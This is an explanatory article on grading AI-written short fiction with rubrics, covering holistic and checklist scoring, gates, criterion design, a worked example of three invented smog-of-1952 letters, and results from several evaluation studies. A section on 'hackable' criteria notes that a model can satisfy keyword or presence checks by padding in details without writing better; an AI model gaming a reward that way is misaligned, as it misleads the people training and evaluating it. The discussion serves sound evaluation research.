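# Grading AI-written fiction with rubrics: pass marks, weights and what a checklist misses

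## What a rubric is, and the three stories used as an example

A rubric is a set of criteria for judging a piece of work, together with rules for judging each criterion and combining the verdicts into a score. Teachers marked essays with rubrics long before AI researchers used them to grade language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers adopted the method because much of what these programs write, unlike the answer to a sum, can't be checked against an answer key. To decide which of two models wrote the better short story, they must either trust a reader's overall impression or write down what the reader should look for.

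Each item on that written list is a criterion, meaning one stated property of the text, such as "the ending is earned". When every criterion takes a plain yes or no, the rubric is a checklist. Teachers often reserve the word "rubric" for a description of what weak, middling and strong work looks like on each criterion, and treat a yes-or-no list as a different tool. AI researchers mostly no longer make that distinction. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers often call rubrics checklists, and the instructions for writing criteria in *Rubricon* (2026) describe a rubric as a "systematic checklist" of statements that a grader can easily verify as true or false. It still helps to keep the words apart, because some rubrics are not checklists, such as one that marks dialogue from 1 to 5.

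### One mark or several

A grader can give a story a single overall mark (holistic scoring) or score each criterion separately (analytic scoring).

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) includes an example of purely holistic grading. The grader is a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, instructed to act as an expert critic who dislikes cliché and "explicit philosophical musings" but has no preference about themes. It reads a story of around 1,000 words, writes a detailed critique, and gives a single score from 0 to 100. It is told to score precisely enough that a difference of one or two points is meaningful. The critique may well mention clichés, but readers can't tell how much they lowered the score.

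*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), by contrast, used human assessors, who read each complete story and gave it five separate marks from 0 to 100, including one for character and one for how faithfully it followed its prompt. The guidelines list both virtues and penalties. Under character, for example, a story loses marks if its people are interchangeable or if somebody acquires a skill without any build-up. If a story gets 90 for following the prompt and 40 for character, its author can see that the characters need work.

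Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, add a finer-grained type of rubric, which they call atomic. Each criterion is a minimal yes-or-no proposition, so an atomic rubric is a checklist under another name. A well-documented checklist for fiction is the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, which Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, built with the help of creative-writing experts. It has 14 yes-or-no tests. Ten other experts applied them to 48 stories, with three experts grading each story, and wrote a short reason for every answer. The final mark is the number of tests passed, and the designers insist that no single test settles whether a story is creative. More recently, *NarrativeLoom* (2026) gave the tests to four reviewers with backgrounds in screenwriting, production and journalism.

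Some graders combine both approaches. The model judge in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) gets four criteria, each with four described levels from novice to exceptional, and must weigh them together to give one creativity mark between 1 and 100. *The Rules of the Game* calls this implicit aggregation and points out the drawback that nobody can see how much each criterion contributed.

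None of these suits every purpose. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) repeats the standard view in education that a holistic mark is quicker to give but less informative. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, call checklists easy to add up but coarse. That is a problem for fiction, because an ending that almost works gets the same "no" as a missing one.

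### Two things called a threshold

"Threshold" can mean a pass mark on one criterion. For example, a grader might require a score of at least 0.5 for the ending, on a scale from 0 to 1, or a length of at least 600 words. A story that falls short loses only the credit for that criterion. But people also use the word for a gate, a criterion that a story must meet to pass at all.

The scoring system in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has both, one stacked on the other. Each criterion gets a score between 0 and 1. Anything below 0.5 counts as a failure, and anything from 0.5 up to (but not including) 1 counts as partial satisfaction. That is the pass mark. Some of the criteria carry the label "essential", and here the gate comes in:

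final reward = content gate × format gate × weighted sum of the criterion scores

Each gate is either 1 or 0. The content gate is 0 if a text fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. The format gate is 0 if the text has faults such as repetition loops or a lapse into another language. The rest of the score is multiplied by both gates, so a 0 on either makes the whole score 0. This limits compensation, in which a text makes up for failing one criterion by passing others. In an ordinary total, a text can fail an essential criterion and make up the points on less important ones.

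*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, shows how much difference this makes. It gave 16 models 223 problems from fields such as acquisitions, contract negotiation and clinical pharmacy, and scored an answer at zero if it failed any mandatory criterion. The best model met every mandatory criterion on 27.9% of the tasks. Answers that scored zero still met roughly half of the non-mandatory criteria, so without this rule they would have received partial credit for polished work on the wrong problem.

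A pass mark can also apply to the total score, and this is easy to confuse with a gate. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) discards any answer whose total score does not exceed a set minimum. Under such a rule, a text can still make up for failing some criteria by meeting others. If ten criteria count equally and the text needs to meet seven, it can pass by meeting any seven of them.

### What the scores are for, and who gives them

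Researchers use rubrics to rank models, as Maloo does, and to filter text. For *Writer-R1* (2026), a system for open-ended writing, a model produced five answers to each request, and only the answer with the highest rubric score became a training example. Researchers also use rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model produces text, receives a score for it, and shifts towards text that scores highly. RubricHub uses the same rubrics for both filtering and reinforcement learning. It pairs about 110,000 questions with rubrics, and those for writing average more than 30 criteria each.

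Anyone who designs a rubric must also choose who will apply it. Chakrabarty and colleagues wanted experts, including professors, literary agents and graduate students of fiction, partly because earlier studies had found crowd workers (people paid online by the task) poor at telling machine text from human text. They also cite an estimate that 33 to 46% of crowd workers were using language models to do such tasks for them. Experts are a small part of any story's readership, so *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) used both 28 trained writers and 131 lay readers recruited online, though its judges compared excerpts side by side instead of filling in a rubric.

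Model judges are language models that grade texts when there are too many for people to read. Li and colleagues use a simple program to check things like word count and format, and a model judge to assess qualities such as tone.

### The brief, the criteria and the stories

The following example is invented, and no model received this brief. The faults in the stories are deliberate, so that readers can agree on the individual verdicts and then consider what overall judgment they support.

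The brief is to write a story of 600 to 800 words in the form of a letter, set in London during the smog of December 1952.

The event is real. From Friday 5 to Tuesday 9 December 1952, cold and windless weather trapped coal smoke over the city. The government put the deaths at about 4,000, and modern estimates run from 10,000 to 12,000. Public transport stopped, apart from the Underground. The smog got indoors, and film screenings ended early because audiences could not see the screen.

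A grader answers yes or no to ten criteria: three on format (F), three on history (H) and four on literary quality (L).

| | Criterion | Story A | Story B | Story C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Length is 600 to 800 words | pass | fail | pass |
| F2 | The story takes the form of a letter | pass | pass | pass |
| F3 | No headings or notes outside the story | pass | fail | pass |
| H1 | No event contradicts the historical record | pass | pass | fail |
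| H2 | No object, institution or expression from after 1952 | pass | fail | pass |
| H3 | At least two details specific to that place and week | pass | pass | pass |
| L1 | The ending is earned | fail | pass | pass |
| L2 | The voice is distinct and steady | fail | pass | pass |
| L3 | No reliance on cliché | fail | pass | pass |
| L4 | Events and physical positions stay consistent | pass | pass | pass |

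Two of the literary criteria resemble Torrance tests. L1 is a shorter version of the test of whether the end of a story feels "natural and earned, as opposed to arbitrary or abrupt". Another test is whether the writing is original and free of any clichés. L3 is less strict and penalises only relying on stock phrases, since a letter-writer in 1952 might well use one or two. H3 is meant to catch stories that could happen in any foggy London winter, so the abandoned film counts towards meeting it but yellow fog at the window doesn't.

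Story A is tidy but lifeless, and it fails L1, L2 and L3. A typist writes home to her mother about the stopped buses and the film she could not see. She calls the fog a blanket and the silence deafening. On the last morning the sun breaks through, and she realises that she was stronger than she knew. Everything is the right length, in the right place and true to the week, but the voice could be anybody's and nothing in the letter leads up to her realisation.

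Story B is by a strong but careless writer. A bus conductor writes to the brother he fell out with years ago. He is dry and funny, and his last line changes the meaning of the first paragraph. But the letter is 830 words long, which fails F1, and a note after the signature explains the Great Smog to the reader, which fails F3 (a postscript to the brother would have been fine). The story also fails H2 because the radio on the kitchen shelf is a transistor radio. A valve radio would have passed, but the first commercial transistor radio, the Regency TR-1, came out in 1954, and the smog was in December 1952.

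Story C is just as strong, and more careful. A widow writes to her son abroad in a consistent voice, and she stops at the right moment. Halfway through, she remembers the crowds at the young Queen's coronation. Elizabeth II came to the throne on 6 February 1952 but was not crowned until 2 June 1953, nearly six months after the date on the letter. The widow can't be remembering that coronation, so the story fails H1. It does not also fail H2, which covers objects, institutions and expressions, because a single error would then lose the story two points.

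### Seven, seven and nine

The simplest total gives a story 1 for each criterion it passes and 0 for each one it fails, then adds up the ten numbers. Stories A and B each get 7, and Story C gets 9.

Ranking C first seems defensible, at least for a reader who can forgive the coronation, but the tie between A and B is much harder to accept. An editor could quickly fix Story B by cutting thirty words, deleting the note and replacing the radio. Story A has faults in every paragraph, so no quick edit would help it. Yet if the count were used as a training reward, both stories would get 0.7, and training would not push a model from writing like A towards writing like B.

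*QUIET* (2026) objects to rubric totals for this reason. Adding up scores assumes that quality is a sum of separate parts, each worth a fixed amount wherever it occurs. In the plain count, thirty surplus words count as much against a story as a lifeless ending. Unequal weights would break the tie, but the total would still be a sum of separate parts. In A's favor, its three failures may be a single fault, lifelessness, counted under three headings, whereas B's are three separate mistakes. A magazine with a hard limit of 800 words also could not print B as it stands.

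A pass mark on the total does not help much. All three stories pass at seven, and only C passes at eight, despite its impossible memory. A pass mark of ten out of ten would reject all three, and probably a good deal of fine fiction too. The 12 stories from *The New Yorker* in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study passed 84.7% of the Torrance tests on average, or about 12 out of 14.

The remaining option is to use gates. Historical fiction should get its history right, so it would be reasonable to make H1 and H2 gates. Stories B and C would then both score zero, and Story A would win.

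## Choosing what to grade

The choice of criteria does much to determine the result before anyone reads a story. In the smog example, A and B tie with seven passes each on ten criteria. Without F3, the ban on headings and notes, B would still have seven passes but A would have six. Most builders start with the brief when choosing criteria.

### What the brief demands

The brief sets a length, a form, a place and a week, and F1 and F2 come directly from it. Simple programs can check some of these demands. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write such programs from the prompt alone.

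Other requirements are implicit. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a walking tour for the elderly, which needs rest breaks whether or not anybody asks for them. H2 comes from a similar implicit requirement, that a letter from December 1952 mustn't mention things from 1954.

But the brief leaves out nearly everything that makes a story worth reading. Story A is the dullest of the three, even though it meets all of the brief's stated and unstated requirements.

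### A standing list of craft qualities

To catch dullness, a rubric builder can borrow a general list and use it for every text. Broad (2003), in *What We Really Value*, a book about how American college teachers grade writing, reproduces a popular one: ideas, organization, voice, word choice, sentence fluency, conventions and presentation. The Torrance Test is a similar list for fiction, and L1 to L4 would suit any story. Because every text gets the same questions, a researcher can also compare the scores of a smog letter and a ghost story.

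The drawback of fixed criteria is that they miss whatever is particular to the task. According to *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), they overlook the distinctive features of specialized writing, can't adapt to specific requirements on style, format or length, and don't check whether the writer used the source material supplied. Story C might do very well on the seven traits above, since none of them concerns the date of the coronation.

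### Criteria written for one prompt

Wu and colleagues used a new list of criteria for each of the 1,000 writing tasks in their benchmark. Claude 3.7 wrote five criteria per task, each with a name, a description and a set of scoring levels, and human annotators checked that the criteria were reasonable. A grader marks the text from 1 to 10 on each criterion and averages the five marks. The results agreed with human judgments 84% of the time, compared with 67% and 58% for two fixed lists.

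That is a large improvement, but only 183 of the tasks are literature or art, so it may not fully carry over to fiction. Tailored lists also make scores harder to compare across prompts, because a 7 for a smog letter and a 7 for a sales pitch are averages over different criteria.

Weng and colleagues, who also write criteria for each prompt, add the useful requirement that a criterion should still separate texts that are all broadly acceptable. Three of the ten smog criteria don't meet it, because all three stories are letters (F2), have their two period details (H3) and keep their events straight (L4). These criteria do nothing to rank A, B and C, though a rubric builder might keep them anyway because the next story may not be a letter.

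### What experts say about real stories

An experienced editor will notice faults that nobody would think of when writing a list. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* describes a way to turn comments on such faults into a rubric for a weaker grader.

First the expert and the weaker grader each critique and score the same short stories. A strong language model then receives ten of the stories with both sets of comments and scores. It looks for what the weaker grader keeps missing, drafts criteria with weights, and writes them up as full grading instructions that cover what to look for, how to score it, and how to add up the points. The emphasis is on what makes one story deserve a higher score than another. Drafts vary a lot in quality, so the researchers generated 20 at a time, compared the scores each one produced with the expert's on 800 other stories,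 and kept the best three.

The "expert" was Claude Opus 4.1, standing in for a human, and the weaker grader was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. To test the rubrics, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write stories that scored well on them, then had the expert judge the results. Training directly on the expert's scores raised story quality by 39 points out of 100. Training with the rubrics achieved up to 35% of that gain and used about a fiftieth as many expert gradings. When the weaker grader had the expert's original instructions but no rubric, training achieved only 8% of the gain.

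The rubric conveyed part of the expert's taste. But rewriting it after the first round of training barely helped, while retraining the grader on the expert's full critiques recovered 80% or more. Either the written criteria left out much of the expert's judgment, or a small model could not apply that judgment from instructions alone.

A rubric based on ten stories can also miss faults that don't appear in any of them. If Story B were among the ten and nothing like Story C was, the rubric might well include an item about radios but none about coronations.

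### What a model writes unaided

The easiest list to produce is one that a model writes from the prompt alone. To measure how good such lists are, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. They deliberately kept difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists, usually into four to six items.

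Model judges then had to pick the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with the human rubric. The figures are the percentage of correct picks; guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

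The human rubrics added another 22 to 28 percentage points across all seven judges tested. Extra computation did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with 32 rubrics of its own than with four. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with just two human criteria picked at random from each list, compared with 58.0% with its own rubric.

The generated rubrics missed many human criteria and added clutter. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of each method's criteria matched no human one. For example, one prompt asked what 120,000 would grow to over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded an answer that asked for the rate, while the model's rubric checked the arithmetic and so favored an answer that had made up a rate of 3%.

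The design may explain some of the gap, because the "correct" choice is a human preference and people wrote the better-performing rubrics. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. The pairs cover chat, instruction following, science, coding and safety, with no category for fiction. Zhang and colleagues warn that yes-or-no criteria may fit creative writing poorly.

### When a checklist changes nothing

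Even a sensible checklist may not improve the grading. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write checklists by six methods and gave them to eight model judges. Each judge first graded every case ten times without a checklist, then used one only where those ten grades differed by more than a set amount.

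This selective use gave a statistically significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and method when judges chose the better of two answers, but no significant improvement when they scored one answer from 1 to 5.

To find out why, the researchers removed items one at a time. In the checklists that had made grading worse, about 40% of the items lowered agreement with the human scores, usually only slightly. But people who read a sample of these items judged over 85% of them usable, and 77% of the usable ones overlapped with items that humans had written for the same tasks.

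Furuhashi and colleagues suspect the human scores are unreliable. Scores from the three experts who graded single answers correlated at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement. People may also write down a requirement and then not hold an answer to it. For example, the word limit in F1 comes from the brief, and any human builder would include it. But a reader who loves Story B may give it top marks without noticing the extra thirty words, and a judge that applies F1 will then agree with that reader less than a judge that ignores it. Lower agreement with overall human scores is therefore a poor reason, by itself, to delete a criterion.

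The overlap seems surprising given Zhang and colleagues' finding that models miss about half or more of what humans would include. The most likely explanation is that models are good at restating what a prompt asks for but much worse at working out what it implies, and Zhang and colleagues chose many of their prompts for their unstated requirements.

### Nine ways to write a bad criterion

Criteria can go wrong in familiar ways, wherever they come from. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* lists nine defects, based on expert critiques of 85 rubrics. Here is how each might appear in a rubric for the smog story.

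| Defect | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No criterion checks that the story is a letter | Add one |
| Bundled | "The story is accurate, moving and the right length" | Split it into three |
| Ungrounded | "All historical details are correct" | Supply dates and sources to check against |
| Subjective | "The letter is engaging" | Define the word, with examples that pass and fail |
| Misaligned | "The story explains what caused the smog" | Delete it; the brief wants a story, not a lesson |
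| Rigid | "The letter mentions a cancelled film" | Accept any detail specific to that week |
| Redundant | "No clichés" and "No stock phrases" | Keep one |
| Hackable | "The words *fog* or *smoke* appear ten times" | Ask what the smog changes in the story |
| Badly weighted | Five points for length, one for the ending | Give the ending more |

The misaligned criterion would reward the explanatory note that spoils the end of Story B. The ten-item checklist has defects too. L1 and L2 are subjective because they don't define "earned" or "distinct". Fixing a subjective criterion can also make it too rigid, as when "engaging" becomes "opens with a question".

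A model asked what is wrong with a rubric often gives the wrong diagnosis, and it is likely to report a fault even when there is none. The researchers planted eight of the nine defects (all but bad weighting) in 60 expert-written rubrics and showed the results to Claude Opus 4.8, mixed with the untouched originals. It gave the right diagnosis 56.7% of the time. It labeled rubrics misaligned far too often, missed all 60 ungrounded rubrics, and recognized only 18% of the sound ones as sound.

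A more methodical check is to ask several people, about each criterion separately, whether it is essential. The *Guide* scores the answers with an old formula from personnel psychology:

(votes for "essential" − half the panel) ÷ half the panel

If four out of five panel members call a criterion essential, it scores 0.6. A negative score means that most of the panel did not call it essential. By this measure, 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more credit for the less essential criteria. But GPT-5.5 played all five panel members, so this is a disagreement between experts and a model about what matters, and the experts may sometimes have been right.

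### Present, or doing some work

Hackable criteria damaged those panel scores more than any other planted defect. The researchers made them by replacing a substantive test with something easy to count, such as a keyword, a heading or a length.

H3, which requires two details of the week, comes close to this, but Story A and Story B both pass it equally. Story A mentions the stopped buses and the missed film, but the typist's letter would read much the same without them. In Story B, a bus conductor writes to his brother only because the stopped buses have left him at home with time to do it.

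A different criterion would separate the two stories: "At least one detail of the smog changes what somebody does, knows or decides." Story A fails it and Story B passes. Most criteria that require an element to be present have a counterpart that requires it to do something in the story. For example, a rubric can require a metaphor that reveals something about the person using it, rather than just any metaphor, and a conversation that changes something between the speakers, rather than just dialogue.

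Criteria that check whether something is present are quicker to judge, and graders will probably agree on them more. But they are also easier for a model to satisfy without writing any better, since it can add a period detail to any paragraph. The *Guide* accepts a minimum number of items if each must also pass a test of substance, so H3 could keep its two details and require that one of them matter.

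### Criteria that turn up during the reading

A more basic objection would apply even to a list with none of these defects. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that graders of complex work often discover what matters only as they read. A reader of Story C might decide that its strength lies in what the widow avoids telling her son, which none of the ten criteria covers. Sadler, writing about universities, points out that a teacher in this position is stuck, because giving students the list amounts to a promise to grade by nothing else. Some teachers quietly adjust the marks on the listed criteria until the total is what they think it should be.

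Sadler thinks a longer list wouldn't solve this, because any list is a sample from a much larger pool. Published lists for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, and Sadler once gathered more than 50 from such lists without exhausting them. Broad reached a similar conclusion after counting 89 distinct criteria in use at a writing program whose teachers graded without a rubric and argued over their verdicts. He compares the usual short list to the Vinland Map, which correctly shows a large piece of land west of Greenland but is too crude to guide a drive from Chicago to Los Angeles.

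Under Sadler's strict test, a list of criteria is complete only if every outstanding work excels on every criterion and every work that is strong on every criterion is good. The Torrance tests don't meet the first condition if fiction from *The New Yorker* counts as outstanding, because those stories failed about two of the 14 tests. The smog checklist probably wouldn't meet the second. With a few odd turns of phrase and an early hint of what the typist will realize, her letter in Story A could pass all ten criteria and still be dull.

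Broad recommends reading first and writing the list afterwards. His *Instructions for Classroom Dynamic Criteria Mapping* (2005) describes how teachers and students can work out what the teacher values in actual student work. *Organic Writing Assessment* recounts how other writing programs have since adopted or adapted the method. Criteria are also easier to revise for language models than for students, who may have been promised that the criteria will stay the same. A builder can read twenty stories, add what the list missed, and grade all of them again.

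Zhang and colleagues, though, kept their annotators from seeing any answers, because someone who already prefers Story B may write criteria that Story B happens to pass. A sensible compromise is to revise the list on one batch of stories and use it on another. The researchers working with Claude Opus 4.1 did something similar, drawing their rubrics from some stories and checking them on others.

This improves the list but doesn't fully answer Sadler, because the next batch may contain a story that is good in a way nobody has met before. Weng and colleagues partly allow for this by having a model judge give each text a separate overall score, since criteria judged one at a time can miss how the parts of a text work together. They combine this score with those from the criteria and the programs. Sadler had already noted that an overall mark added to a list includes qualities the list covers,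 so a good ending counts twice.

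## Turning a literary judgement into a pass-or-fail test

Hardly anyone would object to L1, "the ending is earned", as a goal for a story, but it doesn't define "earned". One grader may take it to mean that earlier events prepare for the ending, and another that the characters deserve what happens to them. To make L1 a usable test, a rubric builder has to decide how many answers to allow, what exactly a grader should look for, and how well a story must do to pass.

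### Yes or no, or a longer scale

Chakrabarty and colleagues made each of their Torrance tests a yes-or-no question, partly because a 1971 study had found that the number of points on a rating scale made no difference to its reliability or validity. Yes-or-no answers are also easy to count, and a grader can't avoid deciding by choosing the middle of the scale.

A third answer, "partly", helps when somebody is going to revise the story. But if the result must be a pass or a fail, somebody still has to decide whether "partly" counts as a pass.

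Longer scales record finer differences, but graders agree exactly less often. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) had a model judge grade 100 invented chatbot conversations and compared its answers with reference labels. The judge matched the label 87% of the time on a yes-or-no question about factual accuracy, but only 38 to 58% of the time on four graded scales for qualities such as naturalness. On those scales, it was usually within one step of the label.

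That doesn't show that yes-or-no questions are better. Agreement by luck is more likely with two options than with several, and facts may be easier to judge than naturalness. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.72 for naturalness and 0.64 for factual accuracy, though the two figures come from different versions of kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against using this evidence to rank the types of criterion.

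There is one small comparison for fiction. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a model judge compared machine-written stories with professional ones on scales of three, five and seven points. Its rankings correlated with those of experts at −0.07, 0.22 and 0.01 respectively. The five-point scale did best, but the differences may well be noise, because there were only 12 groups of stories and there is no obvious reason for seven points to do about as badly as three.

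The same researchers found that converting the five-point answers into passes and fails brought the rankings closer to the experts'. So a rubric can let the grader answer on a scale and still count only passes.

### Rewriting "the ending is earned"

According to the short explanation given with the Torrance version of L1, a strong ending comes because the story has reached the moment it was leading to, whereas a weak one comes because the writer was tired of writing. A strong ending also "offers a sense of closure", resolves the central conflicts and leaves the reader feeling that the story was worthwhile.

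This is much clearer than "earned" alone, but it covers several properties. A story can prepare carefully for an ending that ties up nothing, and two graders who follow the same explanation could then disagree without either having misread it. A gradable version picks one property, and preparation seems the closest to what "earned" means:

> Quote the last important change in the story and an earlier passage that prepares for it. Pass the story if the change would be harder to believe or understand without that passage. Otherwise, fail it.

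Story A fails because the typist realizes she was stronger than she knew, but nothing she has written about buses or the cinema prepares the reader for it. Story B passes because its last line changes the meaning of the first paragraph and would mean little without that paragraph.

Rao and Callison-Burch require the judge to give a reason of one or two sentences, citing evidence, with every verdict. They caution that a model may produce its explanation after reaching its verdict, so a sensible reason doesn't prove that the model judged sensibly. But other people can still check whether a quoted passage is in the story. The judge also assesses each criterion separately, so that its assessment of the voice, for instance, is less likely to affect its verdict on the ending. It may answer "cannot assess", which would suit H1 when a grader doesn't know a date.

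Examples help most when they are close calls. A superb ending and a missing one tell a grader little about where the line is. For L1, a useful pair might be two more versions of the typist's letter:

- **Just above the line.** Early on, she mentions that she always waits for her sister before crossing the main road. In the last paragraph she leads a stranger across it in the smog. The link is rather neat, but it is there, so the story passes.
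- **Just below the line.** She leads the stranger across in the same words, but nothing earlier suggests that crossing a road was ever difficult for her. The story fails.

Examples may help only modestly. When Rao and Callison-Burch gave a model judge five graded examples for marking chemistry answers, its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. The five examples were balanced between passes and fails but were not necessarily borderline cases, and marking chemistry depends less on taste than marking fiction does.

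The rewritten L1 also leaves out a good deal, including surprise. The experts who applied the Torrance test praised endings that were surprising yet inevitable, but the new version checks only for something like inevitability. A story could pass easily even if a reader could predict its ending from the first line.

A criterion that requires a change can also fail a good quiet ending. Suppose the widow in Story C almost tells her son that she is ill, but instead asks whether he has enough socks and signs her name. The ending works because nothing changes, but a literal-minded grader would find no change to quote and would fail it. The builder could add that a change may be something the reader expected that doesn't happen. Each such addition makes the criterion fairer to another kind of ending but harder to apply.

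### How eight experts produced 14 tests

The Torrance Test of Creative Writing turns literary judgments into pass-or-fail questions. It takes its four headings (fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration) from the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a set of psychological tests from 1966 that measure how people come up with ideas. Chakrabarty and colleagues applied the headings to finished stories, since nobody can watch a language model's creative process the way a psychologist watches a person.

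They recruited eight experts: three university teachers of creative writing, three students on graduate fiction programs, a novelist for young adults and a screenwriter. Each had 20 minutes to write up to five measures under each heading, at first without a story in front of them, so that they would think in general terms. The experts then read a very short story from *The New Yorker* and revised their lists.

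This produced 126 measures, many of them near-duplicates. Three researchers sorted them into 14 groups and took the most fully worded measure from each. GPT-4 rewrote any that weren't already questions. It also drafted an explanation of what experts would mean by each question, and three experts corrected the drafts.

Some tests had broad support, but others each came from only one expert. Six of the eight experts proposed something about character development, while only one, a lecturer, proposed a test of endings.

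Some of the questions are fairly concrete, such as "Does the writer make the fictional world believable at the sensory level?" Others rely heavily on the rater's judgement, such as whether the story contains turns "that are both surprising and appropriate". A few combine several properties. The coherence test, for example, is whether the parts form a "unified, engaging, and satisfying whole", but a story can easily be unified without being engaging.

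### What ten other experts found

The 12 professional stories in the trial were by writers including Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux. The researchers summarized each plot in a sentence and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each write a story from it. The models often wrote too little, so the researchers made them expand each draft, up to 20 times, until it was within 200 words of the original. This kept length from affecting the verdicts, but the repeated padding may have made the models' stories worse.

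The ten experts read the stories in groups of four, shuffled and without authors' names. Three experts judged each group, giving 2,016 verdicts in total. The table shows how often stories passed each test. The model column gives the best result among the three models on that test. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Test | Professional stories | Best model of 2023 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
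| **Fluency** | | | |
| Coherence | 92% | 56% | 0.27 |
| Pacing | 94% | 61% | 0.39 |
| Balance of scene and summary | 92% | 58% | 0.27 |
| Metaphor, idiom and allusion | 89% | 36% | 0.37 |
| Ending | 92% | 33% | 0.48 |
| **Flexibility** | | | |
| Balance of inner and outer life | 92% | 36% | 0.32 |
| Range of perspectives | 72% | 19% | 0.44 |
| Surprising but fitting turns | 89% | 31% | 0.39 |
| **Originality** | | | |
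| Theme | 75% | 19% | 0.66 |
| Freedom from cliché | 92% | 44% | 0.40 |
| Form | 64% | 8% | 0.41 |
| **Elaboration** | | | |
| Believable setting | 94% | 58% | 0.33 |
| Characters | 61% | 17% | 0.31 |
| Subtext | 89% | 11% | 0.66 |

Against the professional stories' average of 84.7%, Claude 1.3 passed 30% of the tests, GPT-4 28% and GPT-3.5 9%.

Experts often disagreed about which tests a story passed, and their agreement on single tests averaged 0.41, which researchers usually call moderate. They agreed more on roughly how many tests a story passed, and one expert's total correlated with another's at 0.69.

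This result supports the designers' rule of judging a story only by how many tests it passes. The professional stories support it too, since they failed each test at least occasionally. Even the ending test, if passing it were required, would have rejected a *New Yorker* story in three of 36 readings.

But 0.69 may overstate how well raters agree. Every group contained one published story and three much weaker ones by models, and raters agree on totals more easily when the stories differ so much in quality. They might agree much less about Stories B and C.

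One rater commented that some stories were "excellent" despite failing a test, especially the tests of perspectives and form. Those two tests would suit the smog brief poorly. The brief calls for a letter, which normally has one writer, so all three stories could fail on range of perspectives. The explanation for the form test gives a story told in letters as an example of innovation, so all three could get credit just for following the brief. Two raters also wanted a test of voice, which the 14 tests lack and L2 would add.

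The designers acknowledge that their panel favored "highbrow" literary fiction. The ending test is arguably unfair to playwrights who deliberately deny the audience a resolution, as Brecht did.

The three models also graded the stories. Their agreement with the majority of the experts averaged between −0.01 and 0.04, about what guessing would produce. None of these figures describes current models, either as writers or as judges.

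### Newer models and a shorter test

*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reused the same plots with 17 newer models, the latest from April 2025, but kept only five of the 14 tests. To be kept, a test needed a kappa of at least 0.4 among the original experts, and the model judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had to agree with those experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

The five remaining tests covered endings, perspectives, theme, cliché and form. Subtext had tied for the highest agreement among the experts, so its test must have been dropped because the model judge fell short. The tests of coherence, characters and setting were dropped because the experts disagreed too much. Dropping these three makes the scores more repeatable, but a story no longer loses marks for flat characters. A low kappa doesn't show that a quality is unimportant, since the question may be badly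 worded or experts may differ in taste.

These are the results for some of the strongest models in the study. Each wrote 12 stories, so one story is worth about eight percentage points.

| Model | Ending | Perspectives | Cliché | Form | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 17% | 50% | 50% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 33% | 50% | 58% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83% | 17% | 42% | 17% | 8% |
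| GPT-4.1 | 75% | 25% | 67% | 50% | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75% | 33% | 58% | 42% | 33% |

These figures don't show that DeepSeek-V3 ends stories better than *The New Yorker*, because they and the 2023 figures came from different kinds of graders. Human experts gave the earlier verdicts, while a single model gave these after seeing one passing and one failing example. It passed all 12 of DeepSeek-V3's endings, even though Hou and colleagues had told it to be "extra harsh" and that most answers should be negative. Newer models probably do write better endings than those of 2023, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

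### Choosing where the line goes

Examiners in education and medicine have long had methods for setting pass marks, and two of them would carry over to fiction fairly naturally.

In the Angoff method, named after the American psychologist William Angoff, a panel imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass. For each question, the panelists estimate the chance that this candidate would get it right. They average their estimates for each question, then add the averages to get the pass mark.

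For the smog checklist, a panel of editors might imagine a letter that is barely worth printing. Suppose they give it a 0.9 chance of passing each format criterion, 0.8 for each history criterion and 0.6 for each literary one:

(3 × 0.9) + (3 × 0.8) + (4 × 0.6) = 7.5

A story would then need to pass eight criteria, so Story C would pass and the other two would fail. The method at least requires the editors to state what they expect of an acceptable story. But people find it hard to estimate such chances for an imaginary candidate, and any eight of the ten criteria would still be enough to pass.

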